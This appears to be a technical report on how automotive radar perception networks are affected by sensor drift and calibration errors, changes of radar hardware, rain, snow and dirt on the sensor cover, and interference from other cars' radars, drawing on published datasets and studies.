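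A tracker can bridge a single lost frame but not a long gap, so the timing of the losses also matters. If random disturbances make a network lose a pedestrian in 1 frame out of 10,000 and the losses are independent, one frame goes missing about every eight minutes. If the same losses come from a persistent condition, such as an unfavourable reflection from a wall, they occur together and the network may lose the pedestrian for a full second. Turning such figures into a failure rate for the whole car requires a model of the tracker, the other sensors and how they fail together, and Zhao calls a rigorous method for this an open research question. The calculation also requires a realistic distribution of disturbances, which for radar has to come from measurements of how sensors, weather and other transmitters change the signal.

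## What happens when the radar sensor changes after training?

A network's weights normally stay fixed after training, but the radar that feeds it keeps changing. Its electronics warm up and age, a parking bump can turn it slightly, and a repair shop may repaint the bumper in front of it. The carmaker may also alter the chirps in a software update or switch to another radar model. Gradual changes from temperature, ageing or slow misalignment are called sensor drift. Most drift alters the phase or strength of the signal in individual antennas, so direction measurements become less accurate before distance or speed measurements do.

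### How a phase error moves an object sideways

For the phase difference between neighbouring antennas, Zhou and colleagues give the formula

Δφ = 2π*d* sin θ/λ,

where *d* is the antenna spacing, λ the wavelength and θ the object's direction. At a spacing of half a wavelength, the difference is 180 degrees times sin θ, so an object straight ahead should produce none. Suppose that errors in the electronics add 2 degrees from each antenna to the next. The radar then calculates sin θ = 2/180, which gives 0.64 degrees, and places the object 1.1 m to the side at a distance of 100 m. For an object at 45 degrees, the same error shifts the direction by 0.9 degrees.

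Errors rarely grow this evenly along the array. In *Automotive Radar Online Channel Imbalance Estimation via NLMS*, Kavousi Ghafi, Lang and colleagues (2025) divide them into a steady slope, which shifts measured directions as in this example, and an irregular remainder, which strengthens the sidelobes, the false peaks on either side of an object's true direction. Strong sidelobes can hide a faint object or be mistaken for an extra one. The team simulated three objects 100 times with random errors of up to 20 degrees in phase and 20 percent in gain. The worst runs showed ghost objects, suppressed objects and shifted directions.

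Irregular errors shift the measured direction less because they partly cancel. With eight antennas and independent errors of about 3 degrees, an object at 100 m would typically appear only 25 cm out of place. A single large error can cause a bigger shift. Kavousi Ghafi and colleagues model a broken solder joint as a phase error of, for example, 30 degrees in one channel. If the joint belonged to the last of eight antennas, the same object would appear about 0.8 degrees, or 1.4 m, out of place.

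### What self-calibration can correct

Manufacturers measure each radar's fixed phase and gain errors at the end of the production line, often in a chamber that absorbs stray echoes, and store corrections. Software in the car can estimate later changes in these errors from the echoes the radar receives during driving.

| Change | What it alters in the data | Does conventional calibration correct it? |
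|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Phase and gain of each channel, especially between chips | Partly, with stored tables and estimates during driving |
| Ageing | Phase and gain of each channel, slowly | Partly, if the radar recalibrates during driving |
| Damaged antenna channel | Phase and gain of that channel | Often, but it may take too long |
| Differences between units | A fixed error pattern for each unit | Mostly, at the factory |
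| Knocked mounting | All directions, by the same angle | Yes for the angle, no for echo strength |
| Bumper shape or new paint | Phase and gain, depending on direction | Not at the factory, partly during driving |
| New chirp settings | Size of the distance and speed cells, range limits | No, because the sensor has no error |
| Another radar model | All of the above, and the number of points per object | No |

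Factory calibration is good but not perfect. After Zhao, Garcia Tejero and colleagues calibrated a 77 GHz car radar, the phase differences between its channels barely varied on the reference targets but varied by up to 5 degrees on other test targets straight ahead.

To correct for temperature, Texas Instruments (2020) published tables for the phase shifters of its AWR2243 chip, covering −40 to 130 °C. The company derived them from a few typical devices, so a chip that deviates from these will keep some error. Radars with several chips can also heat unevenly. In the forum post *AWR2243*, an engineer who had built a radar from four of these chips reported that the master chip heated up more than the others, which changed the phase between transmitters and caused errors in angle. This is a single report, and it doesn't give the size of the error. In laboratory tests of a radar that was not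 designed for cars, *Adaptive Internal Calibration for Temperature-Robust mmWave FMCW Radars* (2025) found that signal strength varied with the chip's internal temperature, and that the relationship differed between antennas. The correction worked only in the setting where the team had fitted it, so it suits a sensor fixed to a bridge better than one on a moving car.

*Automatic Phase Calibration for High-resolution mmWave Sensing via Ambient Radio Anchors* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurements of long-term drift. The researchers calibrated a four-chip radar with 86 antennas in August 2023 and used it to make images on a laboratory motion stage. Three months later the images had blurred, and after another four months the blurring was severe. Recalibration restored the image quality, but it had fallen again seven months later. In measurements repeated over 14 days,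 the phase of each antenna drifted by an average of 0.0005 radians per day, which would add up to about 3 degrees in 100 days. Geng and colleagues calculate that the radar would lose up to 26 percent of its angular resolution in that time, whereas one with eight antennas would lose only 0.26 percent. Drift therefore matters most for the high-resolution radars that carmakers are now adopting.

These measurements cover only the hardware. We found no study that tracks a deployed radar network through years of ageing, so the effect of ageing on missed and ghost objects is inferred from the physics of the array and from tests that swap one sensor for another.

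Calibration during driving can miss some errors. The method that Kavousi Ghafi and colleagues propose estimates errors from ordinary traffic without knowing the objects' true positions. It can find irregular errors, but it cannot distinguish a steady phase slope from objects that are further to one side, so it would not correct the 2-degree slope in the example. Speed is also a problem, because driver-assistance functions usually allow at most a few hundred milliseconds to detect a fault, and many older methods have to wait for a strong echo from a single object.

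Software can find a steady phase slope the same way it finds a knocked mounting, by comparing the apparent movement of stationary objects with the car's own motion. *Robust Radar Mounting Angle Estimation in Operational Driving Conditions* (2025) does this in normal traffic with an inertial sensor and a neural network that estimates the radar's motion, and reports accurate angles on the public RadarScenes recordings. If a knock turns the sensor by 5 degrees, an object at 50 m appears 4.4 m from its true position, which is more than a lane's width. Software can correct this by rotating all detections back by the same angle, but it cannot restore echo strength, because the antenna beam still points the wrong way. A single angle only approximately corrects a phase slope. Subtracting 0.64 degrees corrects objects straight ahead but leaves an error of about 0.26 degrees for objects at 45 degrees.

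An uneven bumper shape, paint or coating delays and weakens the radar signal by different amounts on its way to each antenna. Kavousi Ghafi and colleagues note that a cover's position and properties may change over time, but they do not measure the effect of a repaint. Water, snow and dirt on the cover also disturb the signal.

### Why a network learns its own antenna array

Training fits the weights to the patterns in the recordings, including the sensor's errors. Suppose a radar has the 2-degree slope throughout training, and a lidar supplies the correct positions. The network then learns that a slope of 2 degrees means "straight ahead". If a workshop later replaces the sensor with a perfectly calibrated one, the network's output will become less accurate, with objects at 100 m placed 1.1 m to the other side.

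The way a radar transmits also leaves a pattern in its data. The radar in the public RADIal dataset sends from all its transmitters at once and marks each with a different Doppler shift, so every object appears several times along the speed axis. *Revisiting Radar Perception With Spectral Point Clouds* (Alsharif, Gu and colleagues, 2026) argues that networks trained on this data implicitly learn the repetition. A network that relies on these copies may fail on a radar whose transmitters take turns, because that radar doesn't produce them.

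Mallick, Yim and colleagues (2026), in *Rad-R*, offer the most direct evidence that networks pick up calibration errors. They mounted a four-chip radar on a car and recorded it for five minutes in each of nine conditions: healthy, and mild and severe versions of four faults (vibration, a turned mounting, a partly blocked cover and weakened receivers). The networks had to identify the fault, not detect objects. When training and test data came from the same recordings, the best networks scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines missed and false answers and equals 1 when there are none. When the networks were tested on the severity of each fault that they had not been trained on, and therefore on different recordings, one that read the absolute phase of each antenna fell to 0.49. The team attributes this to phase offsets that stay nearly constant within a recording, so the network can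 recognise the recording instead of the fault.

Rotating the sensor's mounting barely changed the range-Doppler maps, because these average over the antennas. If a knock rotated the mounting, a detector that works on such maps would behave much as before, but every direction it passed on would be wrong.

### Training on one radar and testing on another

*Off-the-shelf sensor vs. experimental radar* (Scheiner, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) reports the clearest test of a large sensor change, carried out at Mercedes-Benz. One car had four standard radars with distance cells of 42 cm, and another had two experimental radars with cells of 15 cm. The researchers grouped detections into objects, calculated up to 98 features for each, and used recurrent neural networks to label each object as pedestrian, bicycle or background.

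In *Understanding Cross-Sensor Feature Variations for Generalizable 3D Perception*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three detectors that combine radar and camera. They trained the detectors on the View-of-Delft dataset and tested them on TJ4DRadSet, then did the reverse. The radars differ greatly, with distance cells of at most 20 cm in View-of-Delft and 86 cm in TJ4DRadSet. They measured performance by mean average precision, which reflects both missed and false detections.

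| Test and measure | Radar used in the test | Trained on the same radar | Trained on the other radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheiner and colleagues, classifier F1 score | Experimental | 95.8% | 28.3% |
| | Standard | 95.5% | 50.7% |
| Scheiner and colleagues, pedestrians and cyclists found | Experimental | 77.2% | 19.2% |
| | Standard | 56.5% | 0.0% |
| Qiu and colleagues, mean average precision | TJ4DRadSet | 35.5–40.3% | 22.0–25.1% |
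| | View-of-Delft | 49.3–54.4% | 31.6–32.7% |

The classifier trained on standard radars labelled almost everything from the experimental ones as background. In a car, that would mean missed pedestrians rather than ghost objects. Scheiner and colleagues suspect the cause is differences in the number of points per object and in the measured echo strength, which each sensor may process differently. Hand-tuned processing can also depend on the sensor. The grouping step is a conventional algorithm, and its best search distance was 1.4 m for the standard radar and 0.4 m for the experimental one. Its quality score fell by about 20 points when the team swapped the settings, though an engineer can see the search distance and change it.

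In both studies the scenes changed together with the radar, so the figures overstate the effect of the sensor alone. Recording the same scenes with two radars on one car would separate the effects. *Dual Radar* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides such recordings, with 10,007 labelled frames. One radar filtered its output lightly and delivered an average of 11,172 points per frame, while the other filtered heavily and delivered 523. The same detector design, trained separately for each radar, scored 35.1 percent on cars with the dense data and 8.1 percent with the sparse data. For cyclists the order was reversed, but both scores were below 2 percent. Zhang and colleagues did not train a detector on one radar's data and test it on the other's. Their recordings would allow this experiment, which would provide better evidence about replacement sensors than any figure in the table.

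Chirp settings have received less attention. If an update halves the sweep from 1 GHz to 500 MHz, distance cells grow from 15 to 30 cm, and a 4.5 m car covers 15 cells instead of 30. The car then appears half as long to a network whose filters span a fixed number of cells. The few tests are encouraging but weak. *DREAM-PCD* (2023) moved an indoor radar from 77–79 GHz to 78–80.2 GHz and lowered its sampling rate, and its network outperformed earlier methods. The thesis *Deep learning for radar data exploitation of autonomous vehicle* (2022) tried networks on street recordings whose range resolution differed by a factor of two from the training data. Those recordings had no labels, so the results could only be judged by eye. *Estimating the Magnitude and Phase of Automotive Radar Signals* (2020) likewise showed nine examples from two real radars for an interference network trained only on simulated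 signals. None of these tests measures how many more pedestrians a system would miss after an update.

### Remedies and their measured gains

Normalisation removes sensor-specific differences before the data reach the network. Mallick and colleagues rescaled signal strengths within each frame and replaced the absolute phase with its change from one chirp to the next. This raised the F1 score on new recordings from 0.545 to 0.612, and most of the gain came from the rescaling. Both scores are somewhat inflated because the team used the test data to choose the best stage of training.

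The phase subtraction cancels any constant error in an antenna, but it also removes the direction of a single object, which appears as a constant phase difference between antennas. It would therefore not suit a network that has to locate objects.

*SCORE-LM* (Mallick and Choi, 2026) used the same recordings but divided each receiving chip's signal by that signal's average over the frame. Its classifier recognised 88.4 percent of faults in recordings left out of training, 15.6 points more than the best earlier network in the comparison. The two networks also differ in other ways, so this normalisation may explain only part of the lead. The data come from one session with one radar, and the classifier assumes that some fault is present.

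Another form of normalisation gives every radar the same kind of output. Alsharif and colleagues merge the repeated copies of each object, keep the strongest cells, and attach details of the direction measurement to each point. With 3.6 percent or more of the cells, their detector consistently beat networks that received the same cells as a range-Doppler map. Better transfer between radars is plausible, but they did not measure it because they tested the detector on only one radar.

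Engineers can also simulate hardware errors during training. Mallick and colleagues randomly rotated the phase, varied the gain of each receiver and switched some receivers off. They don't report separately how much this helped, and their networks that used absolute phase still did poorly on new recordings. For object detection, the simulated errors should include steady slopes, because calibration during driving can leave these behind. Engineers could use measured drift rates and temperature tables to choose realistic sizes for the simulated errors.

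Domain adaptation adjusts the network using data from the new sensor, with or without labels. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, adding 30 percent of the labelled TJ4DRadSet training data raised one detector from 22.0 to 29.9 percent, recovering somewhat more than half of the loss. In the opposite direction, adding the same share of View-of-Delft data raised it from 32.1 to 39.8 percent. Their own training method gained 4.4 to 5.6 points without data from the new sensor, but it varies only the camera images and leaves the radar data unchanged, so this gain is poor evidence that the method can correct for radar drift.

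A network is easier to adapt when the new radar is the same model as the old one. *RadarOSV* (2026) took a network trained on one dataset and adapted it to Roldan and colleagues' Delft data, which came from the same type of radar. After one pass through the new data, its predictions overlapped the correct regions by 25.4 percent on average, compared with 25.0 percent after five passes for a network without the earlier training. The earlier training saves time but barely improves accuracy, and the carmaker has to test the adapted network again.

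The most ambitious remedy prepares the network for a whole range of possible data distributions. If *P* is the distribution of the training data, the engineer looks for weights that minimise

max over *Q* of the average loss under *Q*, with *W*(*P*, *Q*) ≤ ρ.

Here *W* is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the data points of *P* must be moved to obtain *Q*. All distributions within distance ρ of *P* form a Wasserstein ball. In practice, the training program shifts the examples in whatever direction raises the loss most, keeping the average shift within ρ, and then adjusts the weights to the shifted examples. Because only the average is limited, some examples may move far if others stay where they are.

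As with robustness certificates, the result depends on the norm. With the L2 norm and eight antennas, the 2-degree phase slope changes an object's echo by about 15 percent as much as deleting the object would, so a ball can cover the calibration error without covering the deletion. With 64 antennas, the phase error reaches 126 degrees at the far end of the array and changes the echo more than deleting the object would, so any ball that covers the error also covers the deletion. A distance based on physical errors, such as phase slope and gain, would avoid this problem.

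In a project that ran from 2021 to 2025, Graz University of Technology and the chipmaker Infineon planned to develop a Wasserstein method for radar and compare it with normalisation. The final summary in *REPAIR*, the project's entry in the database of the Austrian research funding agency FFG, reports progress against interference but no result for the Wasserstein method.

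## What do rain, snow and fog do to radar networks?

A shower can change a radar's signal within a minute, whereas sensor drift takes months. Radar's reputation for coping with weather is mostly deserved for the air between the radar and the object, except in heavy rain, but much less so for the plastic cover in front of the antennas. Zhou and colleagues list "all-weather operation" among the advantages of high-resolution radars, and Brühl, Ewecker and colleagues (2024), in *Making Radar Detections Safe for Autonomous Driving*, credit radar alone among car sensors with "exceptional environmental and atmospheric robustness". This reputation also doesn't establish how a neural network copes with the altered signal.

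### Losses in the air and on the cover

Fog droplets measure less than 0.1 mm across and hardly disturb radar waves, but many raindrops are 1 to 4 mm wide, comparable to the 3.9 mm wavelength, and absorb or scatter much more. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) publishes a formula for the loss in rain, in ITU's *Specific attenuation model for rain for use in prediction methods* (2005):

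γ = *kR*^α

Here γ is the loss in decibels per kilometre and *R* is the rain rate in millimetres per hour. At 77 GHz, *k* is about 1.13 and α is 0.71 to 0.72, depending on the polarisation of the wave, so heavy rain of 21 or 22 mm per hour causes a loss of 10 dB per kilometre. Measurements agree well with the formula. *Indicators for the Signal Degradation and Optimization of Automotive Radar Sensors* (Hassen, 2006), a dissertation written at Bosch, collected published values of 10 dB per kilometre at 20 mm per hour and 20 dB per kilometre at 50 mm per hour. The formula gives 9 to 10 dB and 18 to 19 dB, respectively.

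Suppose a radar can only just detect a certain pedestrian at 100 m in dry air. Rain that weakens the signal by 10 dB per kilometre causes a 2 dB loss over the 200 m round trip. Because echo power falls with the fourth power of distance, a loss of *L* decibels multiplies the detection range by 10^(−*L*/40). Two decibels therefore reduce it by 11 percent, to 89 m. If a wet radar cover adds a loss of 3 dB in each direction, the total loss is 8 dB and the range drops by 37 percent, to 63 m. A car driving at 20 m/s covers the lost 37 m in just under two seconds. These figures slightly overstate the reduction, because the signal passes through less rain when the pedestrian is closer. Solving for the distance exactly gives reductions of 10 and 34 percent.

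The assumed 6 dB loss for the wet cover is moderate. Hassen stretched wet tissue paper over a radar cover and measured a loss of about 30 dB per millimetre of water, so a film of only 0.1 mm would weaken the signal by roughly 3 dB each way. In a related experiment, Arage, Kuehnle and Jakoby (2006), in *Measurement of wet antenna effects on millimetre wave propagation*, identified the water film as the main reason radars perform poorly in rain and snow. Arage and Hassen are the same engineer, so the two results are not independent. In a separate test by Halmstad University and Volvo Cars, reported in *Effects of Dust and Moisture Surface Contaminants on Automotive Radar Sensor Frequencies* (2025), three millilitres of water on a plastic plate weakened the signal by more than 20 dB one way where the water was deepest. That plate lay flat, whereas water runs off the upright cover of a car's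 radar.

The table applies the range formula to each loss separately. The mud loss comes from the Halmstad and Volvo experiment, the loss for a 0.1 mm water film from Hassen's measurement, and the other losses from Hassen's collection.

| What the signal passes through | Loss there and back | Cut in detection range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m of fog | 0.06 dB | Under 1% |
| 100 m of snowfall | 0.2 dB | 1% |
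| 100 m of rain at 20 mm per hour | 2 dB | 11% |
| 10 m of spray from another vehicle | 2 dB | 11% |
| 0.5 mm of ice on the cover | 4 dB | 21% |
| 0.1 mm of water on the cover | 6 dB | 29% |
| 2 mm of fresh mud on the cover | 16.5 dB | 61% |

Partly dried mud still weakens the signal. After ten minutes in an oven at 42 °C, it still caused a loss of 7 dB, enough to cut the range by a third. Dry dust weakened the signal by at most 3 dB each way. The paper's conclusions put the resulting cut in range at 10 percent, but its formula gives 29 percent.

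Rain also produces its own echoes. According to the values Hassen collected, each cubic metre of air reflects like a surface of about 0.005 m² when rain falls at 20 mm per hour. At 50 m, a cell of the eight-antenna example radar is 15 cm deep and 12 m wide. If the beam is 9 m high, the cell contains about 16 m³ of rainy air, with an echo of −11 dB relative to one square metre. A pedestrian's echo, at 2 to 3 dB, would be about 13 dB stronger than the rain's, close to the 13.4 dB CFAR threshold calculated earlier. With cells 75 cm deep, the margin would shrink to 6 or 7 dB. This calculation puts all the rain in one speed cell, but wind and falling drops spread it over several, which weakens its echo in each one. However, Hassen measured rain echoes 5 to 10 dB stronger than in earlier work, and suspected that splashes from the road contributed.

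These echoes may matter more than the loss along the path. Hassen placed a reflector with an echo comparable to a car's 50 m from a Bosch radar on an airfield. In rain of 10 mm per hour, the reflector's signal-to-noise ratio fell by about 10 dB, although the ITU formula predicts a path loss of only 0.6 dB. At 90 mm per hour it fell by 16 dB, compared with a predicted path loss of 2.9 dB. Hassen attributed the difference to rain echoes that raised the noise, though a wet cover may also have contributed. The measurements come from one storm in July 2005 and an old generation of radar, so the exact figures may not hold for current sensors.

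Snow interferes with radar mostly after it settles on the sensor's cover. Dry snow lets radar waves through, but wet snow absorbs far more, and melting snow can leave a film of water on the cover. *K-Radar* (Paek, Kong and Wijaya, 2022) shows a test car with snow over its front camera, lidar and radar after five minutes of driving in heavy snow. *RADIATE* (Sheeny, De Pellegrin and colleagues, 2020) reports that heavy snowfall can block the sensors within three minutes.

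### When the echo survives and the network fails

If an object's echo falls below the noise, no network can reliably recover the object from that frame. A network can also miss an object that is still clear in the range-Doppler map, because weather has made the object's pattern different from the one the network learned.

An 8 dB loss, as in the worked example, could cause this. The radar corrects the measured echo strength for distance but not for a wet cover, so a typical car's apparent reflection falls from 10 dB to 2 dB, about the same as a pedestrian's. The car's weaker reflections also drop below the detection threshold, so the radar detects fewer points on it. The same two changes may explain why the Mercedes-Benz classifier failed on a different radar.

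Rescaling each frame can compensate for a wet cover that weakens every echo equally. It cannot fully compensate for rain along the path, because that loss grows with distance. In the example, rain weakens the echo from an object at 20 m by 0.4 dB and from one at 100 m by 2 dB. Discarding weak cells before the data reaches the network may remove faint objects entirely. The main K-Radar network by Paek and colleagues keeps only the strongest tenth of the cells, so strong rain echoes near the car could displace a faint object further away.

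RADIATE makes it possible to partly separate the two kinds of loss. Sheeny and colleagues trained two vehicle detectors, based on the standard image networks ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, once on good-weather recordings only and once on a mix of good and bad weather. They tested both versions of each detector on the same images, so the sensor's loss was identical and any difference comes from the training. The table gives average precision in percent.

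| Test scene | ResNet-50, good weather only | ResNet-50, mixed | ResNet-101, good weather only | ResNet-101, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, suburb | 26.5 | 33.5 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Fog, suburb | 47.3 | 48.2 | 48.3 | 51.2 |
| Snow, suburb | 5.5 | 12.8 | 11.2 | 8.1 |
| Night, motorway | 51.8 | 54.7 | 40.5 | 64.3 |
| Overcast, motorway | 47.1 | 42.1 | 41.9 | 44.2 |

Training on bad weather improved detection in rain by 7.1 and 2.8 points, even though the mixed set had fewer than half as many images. Some of the original loss in rain may therefore have come from the network rather than the radar data. However, one detector also gained 24 points at night, although darkness does not affect radar. The mixed set included night recordings, so the detector may have learned similar motorway scenes. The smaller gains in rain could have the same cause.

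Overall precision rose by less than one point for both detectors, and Sheeny and colleagues concluded that weather has little or no effect on radar detection. But other scenes make up most of that average, so it does not show the change in rain. The radar is also unusual for a car because it rotates and does not measure speed.

### What the weather recordings contain

K-Radar is the main public dataset for high-resolution radar in bad weather. Paek and colleagues recorded 58 drives in South Korea, most about a minute long, and trained a radar network and a similar lidar network to find sedans. The table gives each network's average precision in percent, first for 3D boxes, then for boxes seen from above. A predicted box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box exceeded 30 percent of their combined volume or area.

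| Weather | Frames (drives) | Radar, 3D / from above | Lidar, 3D / from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 12,781 (19) | 49.9 / 58.5 | 52.3 / 56.6 |
| Overcast | 825 (2) | 56.7 / 64.2 | 56.0 / 61.0 |
| Fog | 3,578 (6) | 52.8 / 76.2 | 42.2 / 52.0 |
| Rain | 4,780 (8) | 42.0 / 58.4 | 44.5 / 57.8 |
| Sleet | 7,040 (12) | 41.5 / 60.3 | 22.7 / 23.1 |
| Light snow | 2,237 (4) | 50.6 / 57.6 | 40.6 / 51.6 |
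| Heavy snow | 3,753 (7) | 44.5 / 56.6 | 29.7 / 30.8 |

The frame counts cover the whole dataset, but only about half of the frames are in the test set. In sleet and heavy snow, the lidar network lost nearly half or more of its precision, while the radar network's bird's-eye-view precision barely changed. This is good evidence that radar withstands such weather better than lidar, but weaker evidence that weather doesn't affect radar, because the radar network's 3D precision fell by about 8 points in rain and sleet. In rain, the lidar network's 3D precision was slightly higher than the radar network's.

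Direct comparisons between weather types can mislead, as the fog result shows. Fog cannot plausibly have raised the radar's result from 58.5 to 76.2 percent. The traffic was probably easier to detect, because all six fog drives took place by day, on mountain roads or at the roadside. RADIATE has the same weakness, because its rain, fog and snow recordings all come from suburbs and none of its clear-weather recordings do.

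The labels may also favour radar. Annotators drew K-Radar's boxes mainly in the lidar data. When weather hid an object from the lidar, they used the radar image and a dashboard camera instead. An object that appeared in none of the three would have no label, so missing it would not lower the radar network's score.

Newer networks perform better on the same recordings. *RADE-Net* (Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues, 2026) reports a 16.7 percent improvement over the K-Radar baseline and better results than several lidar methods in bad weather. The method shrinks each frame from 260 to 21 megabytes by keeping only the strongest values along the speed and height axes. Without optimisation, this step takes about 1.1 seconds per frame, which is too slow for a radar that delivers ten frames per second.

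K-Radar also includes every weather type in both its training and test data. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) criticises this common practice because it does not show how a detector would perform in weather missing from its training data. A test team could measure this by training a network on data without snow and then testing it in snow.

The datasets contain very little recording of the most severe weather. K-Radar's heavy snow lasts just over six minutes. Under the 3/*n* rule, even zero failures in that time would only support a claim of fewer than about 30 failures per hour. RADIATE has 34 minutes of snow, but only three are labelled. K-Radar defines heavy snow as more than 1 cm per hour but gives no rate for rain, so readers can't tell whether its rain drives resemble the worked example. K-Radar also has no fog at night. The weather results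 above leave out pedestrians, because K-Radar's results cover only sedans and RADIATE's cover only vehicles, including bicycles.

*RAF* (2026), which fuses camera, lidar and radar, sorts the K-Radar drives by how much the camera can see, because a weather label does not record the state of the sensor. In 21 drives the image is clean, in 28 weather obscures part of it, and in 9 weather hides every object. Sorting the drives by the amount of snow or water on the radar's cover would be more useful for judging radar networks.

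### Simulated weather

Simulation could fill these gaps, but the radar simulation in existing benchmarks is crude. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) modifies nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset with rain but no fog or snow, by randomly deleting a chosen share of radar points and adding Gaussian noise to the points' positions.

Real weather removes the weakest points first. An 8 dB loss deletes only those less than 8 dB above the detection threshold, so a truck may keep nearly all its points while a pedestrian disappears. Deleting half the points at random would instead reduce a truck from 40 points to about 20, and a pedestrian with two points would keep at least one 75% of the time. Neither of the benchmark's modifications adds false points from rain or lowers the echo strength of the points that remain. A good score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a network will work well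 in rain.

*4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) simulates weather for cameras and lidar but leaves the radar data unchanged, on the grounds that radar is stable in fog and rain and that no validated models of its degradation exist. This is defensible, but it means the benchmark relies on the assumption that radar is robust and cannot test it. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026), another study of sensor corruption, uses nuScenes but discards its radar data. The railway survey *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) finds few methods for improving radar in bad weather and attributes this to a lack of wave propagation models and recordings.

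*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the most recent test of camera-radar fusion, examines how deliberate interference affects five fusion networks. It applies eight kinds of disturbance to the camera images, some resembling a dirty lens, and three to the radar points, one at a time. The camera disturbances severely reduced performance, while the radar disturbances had a much smaller effect, especially on object detection.

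This does not show that the radar part is robust. Zhou, Wu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the networks' strong reliance on dense camera features, and degraded radar data will hardly affect a network that makes little use of radar. The same network would also benefit little from an intact radar when fog obscures the camera's view.

A more realistic simulation would alter the radar data before applying the CFAR detector. It would weaken each echo according to its distance and the rain rate, subtract the loss from a wet cover, and add rain echoes of measured strength. Engineers could validate it against recordings of the same road dry and wet. The simulation needs data from before detection, but *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that many datasets publish only processed point clouds. K-Radar does include the power in every cell, which would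 be enough to simulate losses and rain echoes.

### Training and fusion for degraded sensors

Developers can use the same simulations for training, so that a network learns to recognise objects with weaker echoes and fewer points. The benefit depends on the simulation's quality. For example, a network trained with randomly deleted points will learn to tolerate gaps, but it will not learn that a wet cover can make a car's echo as weak as a pedestrian's.

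A second remedy is to fuse radar with other sensors. In the simplest form, a gate multiplies the radar features by a weight *w* and the camera features by 1 − *w* before adding them, and a small network sets *w* from the incoming data. The network should raise *w* in dense fog and lower it when there is mud on the radar. Among lidar-radar systems, 3D-LRF adjusts such a gate to the weather, and L4DR combines one with noise removal.

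*Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) describes a camera-lidar system with a separate camera-only path and a router that reweights failing sensors. Training switches sensors off at random so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. The paper simulates fog by removing lidar points according to distance and snow by adding false points, which is closer to real weather than deleting points uniformly.

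The clearest figures on gains and losses also come from camera and lidar. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) repairs a damaged sensor's data before passing them to an existing fusion network, which stays unchanged. Precision improved under 11 of 21 simulated disturbances, by up to 6.6 points in strong sunlight. It fell by less than 0.4 points under several mild disturbances and by 0.3 when the lidar failed completely. Repair therefore helps most when a sensor is badly disturbed but still delivers usable data. The small losses under mild disturbances suggest that repair does little harm in good conditions, though radar may behave differently.

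Choosing the weight for radar is hard because a radar covered in wet snow reports few objects, as does a clean radar on an empty road. If the gate confuses the two, it either relies on a blocked sensor or discards good data. *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets* (2025) tries to estimate the amount of degradation from the camera and radar data. Its degraded examples are synthetic, so the same question arises of whether they resemble real degradation.

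Hassen's dissertation suggests a more direct source of information. Water on the cover reflects part of the transmitted signal back into the radar and shifts the operating point of the mixer diode, which the sensor can measure. Rain just ahead of the car produces nearly the same echo in all the antenna beams, whereas a vehicle usually appears in only one or two. In the 2005 storm, the rain echoes in the radar's four beams differed by at most 3 dB. The gate could use signals like these to detect a wet cover even when the point cloud looks like an empty road. They can't help much when snow covers the radar, camera and lidar at once, because the gate then has no good sensor left to favour. The car then has to slow down or stop.

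## How do radar networks cope with other transmitters?

A car's radar can miss objects when another car's radar is transmitting in the same band. Most car radars share the frequencies from 76 to 81 GHz, and nobody assigns them separate channels. In *Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources* (2026), Longman, Mardiks and colleagues at General Motors consider the interference manageable today because relatively few vehicles carry radar. They expect this to change as the United States, the European Union and Japan make emergency braking standard and carmakers fit more radars to each car.

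### How one radar disturbs another

As described earlier, mixing turns an echo into a constant frequency difference. Another car's chirp usually rises at a different rate, so the difference keeps changing, and the signal gets through only while the two frequencies are close. If the receiver passes differences of up to *F* in either direction and the chirps have slopes *S*₁ and *S*₂, the disturbance lasts for

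*t* = 2*F*/|*S*₁ − *S*₂|.

The radar that Rock and colleagues simulated sweeps 1 GHz in 48 microseconds and receives signals within 20 MHz of its own frequency. An interferer that sweeps 0.6 GHz in 46 microseconds corrupts about 5 microseconds of the radar's sweep, or about a tenth. An interferer that sweeps 1 GHz in 46 microseconds changes frequency at nearly the same rate as the radar, so it corrupts about 44 microseconds, or more than nine tenths.

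If all the radars start at the same frequency and transmit without a pause, both interferers corrupt about 4 percent of the samples over a long series of chirps. But the first leaves a short burst in roughly every third chirp, while the second ruins about one chirp in 23 and leaves the rest clean. A modest change in the other car's settings therefore gives a network a very different input.

Interference can also be far stronger than an echo, because it travels only one way. If an identical radar at distance *d* points straight at the first, its direct signal exceeds the echo of an object at distance *r* by a factor of 4π*r*⁴/(σ*d*²), where σ is the object's echo strength in square metres. If the other car is 50 m away and a pedestrian is 100 m away, the factor is about 280,000, or 54 decibels. The Fourier transforms make up much of this difference, because they gather the pedestrian's echo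 into one cell and spread the interference over the whole map. But with 4 percent of the samples corrupted, the pedestrian's echo is only about 11 decibels above the interference, below the 13.4-decibel CFAR threshold calculated earlier. The echo of a pedestrian at 50 m would easily exceed the threshold.

This spreading explains why interference mostly causes missed objects. A ghost object can appear when the other radar has the same slope and nearly the same timing, which rarely happens by accident. The frequency difference then stays constant, as it does for an echo.

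Longman and colleagues simulated a six-lane motorway with 49, 143 or 334 vehicles. In light traffic, the radar under test detected its target more than 95 percent of the time. In the worst cases, with many radar-equipped vehicles, this fell below 20 percent. Results were worse in medium traffic than in heavy traffic, where vehicles blocked more of each other's signals. The team also exposed real radars to up to 30 others, in a test chamber and outdoors, and the measurements agreed with the simulation to within about 1.5 decibels. Radars with similar chirps interfered with each other most.

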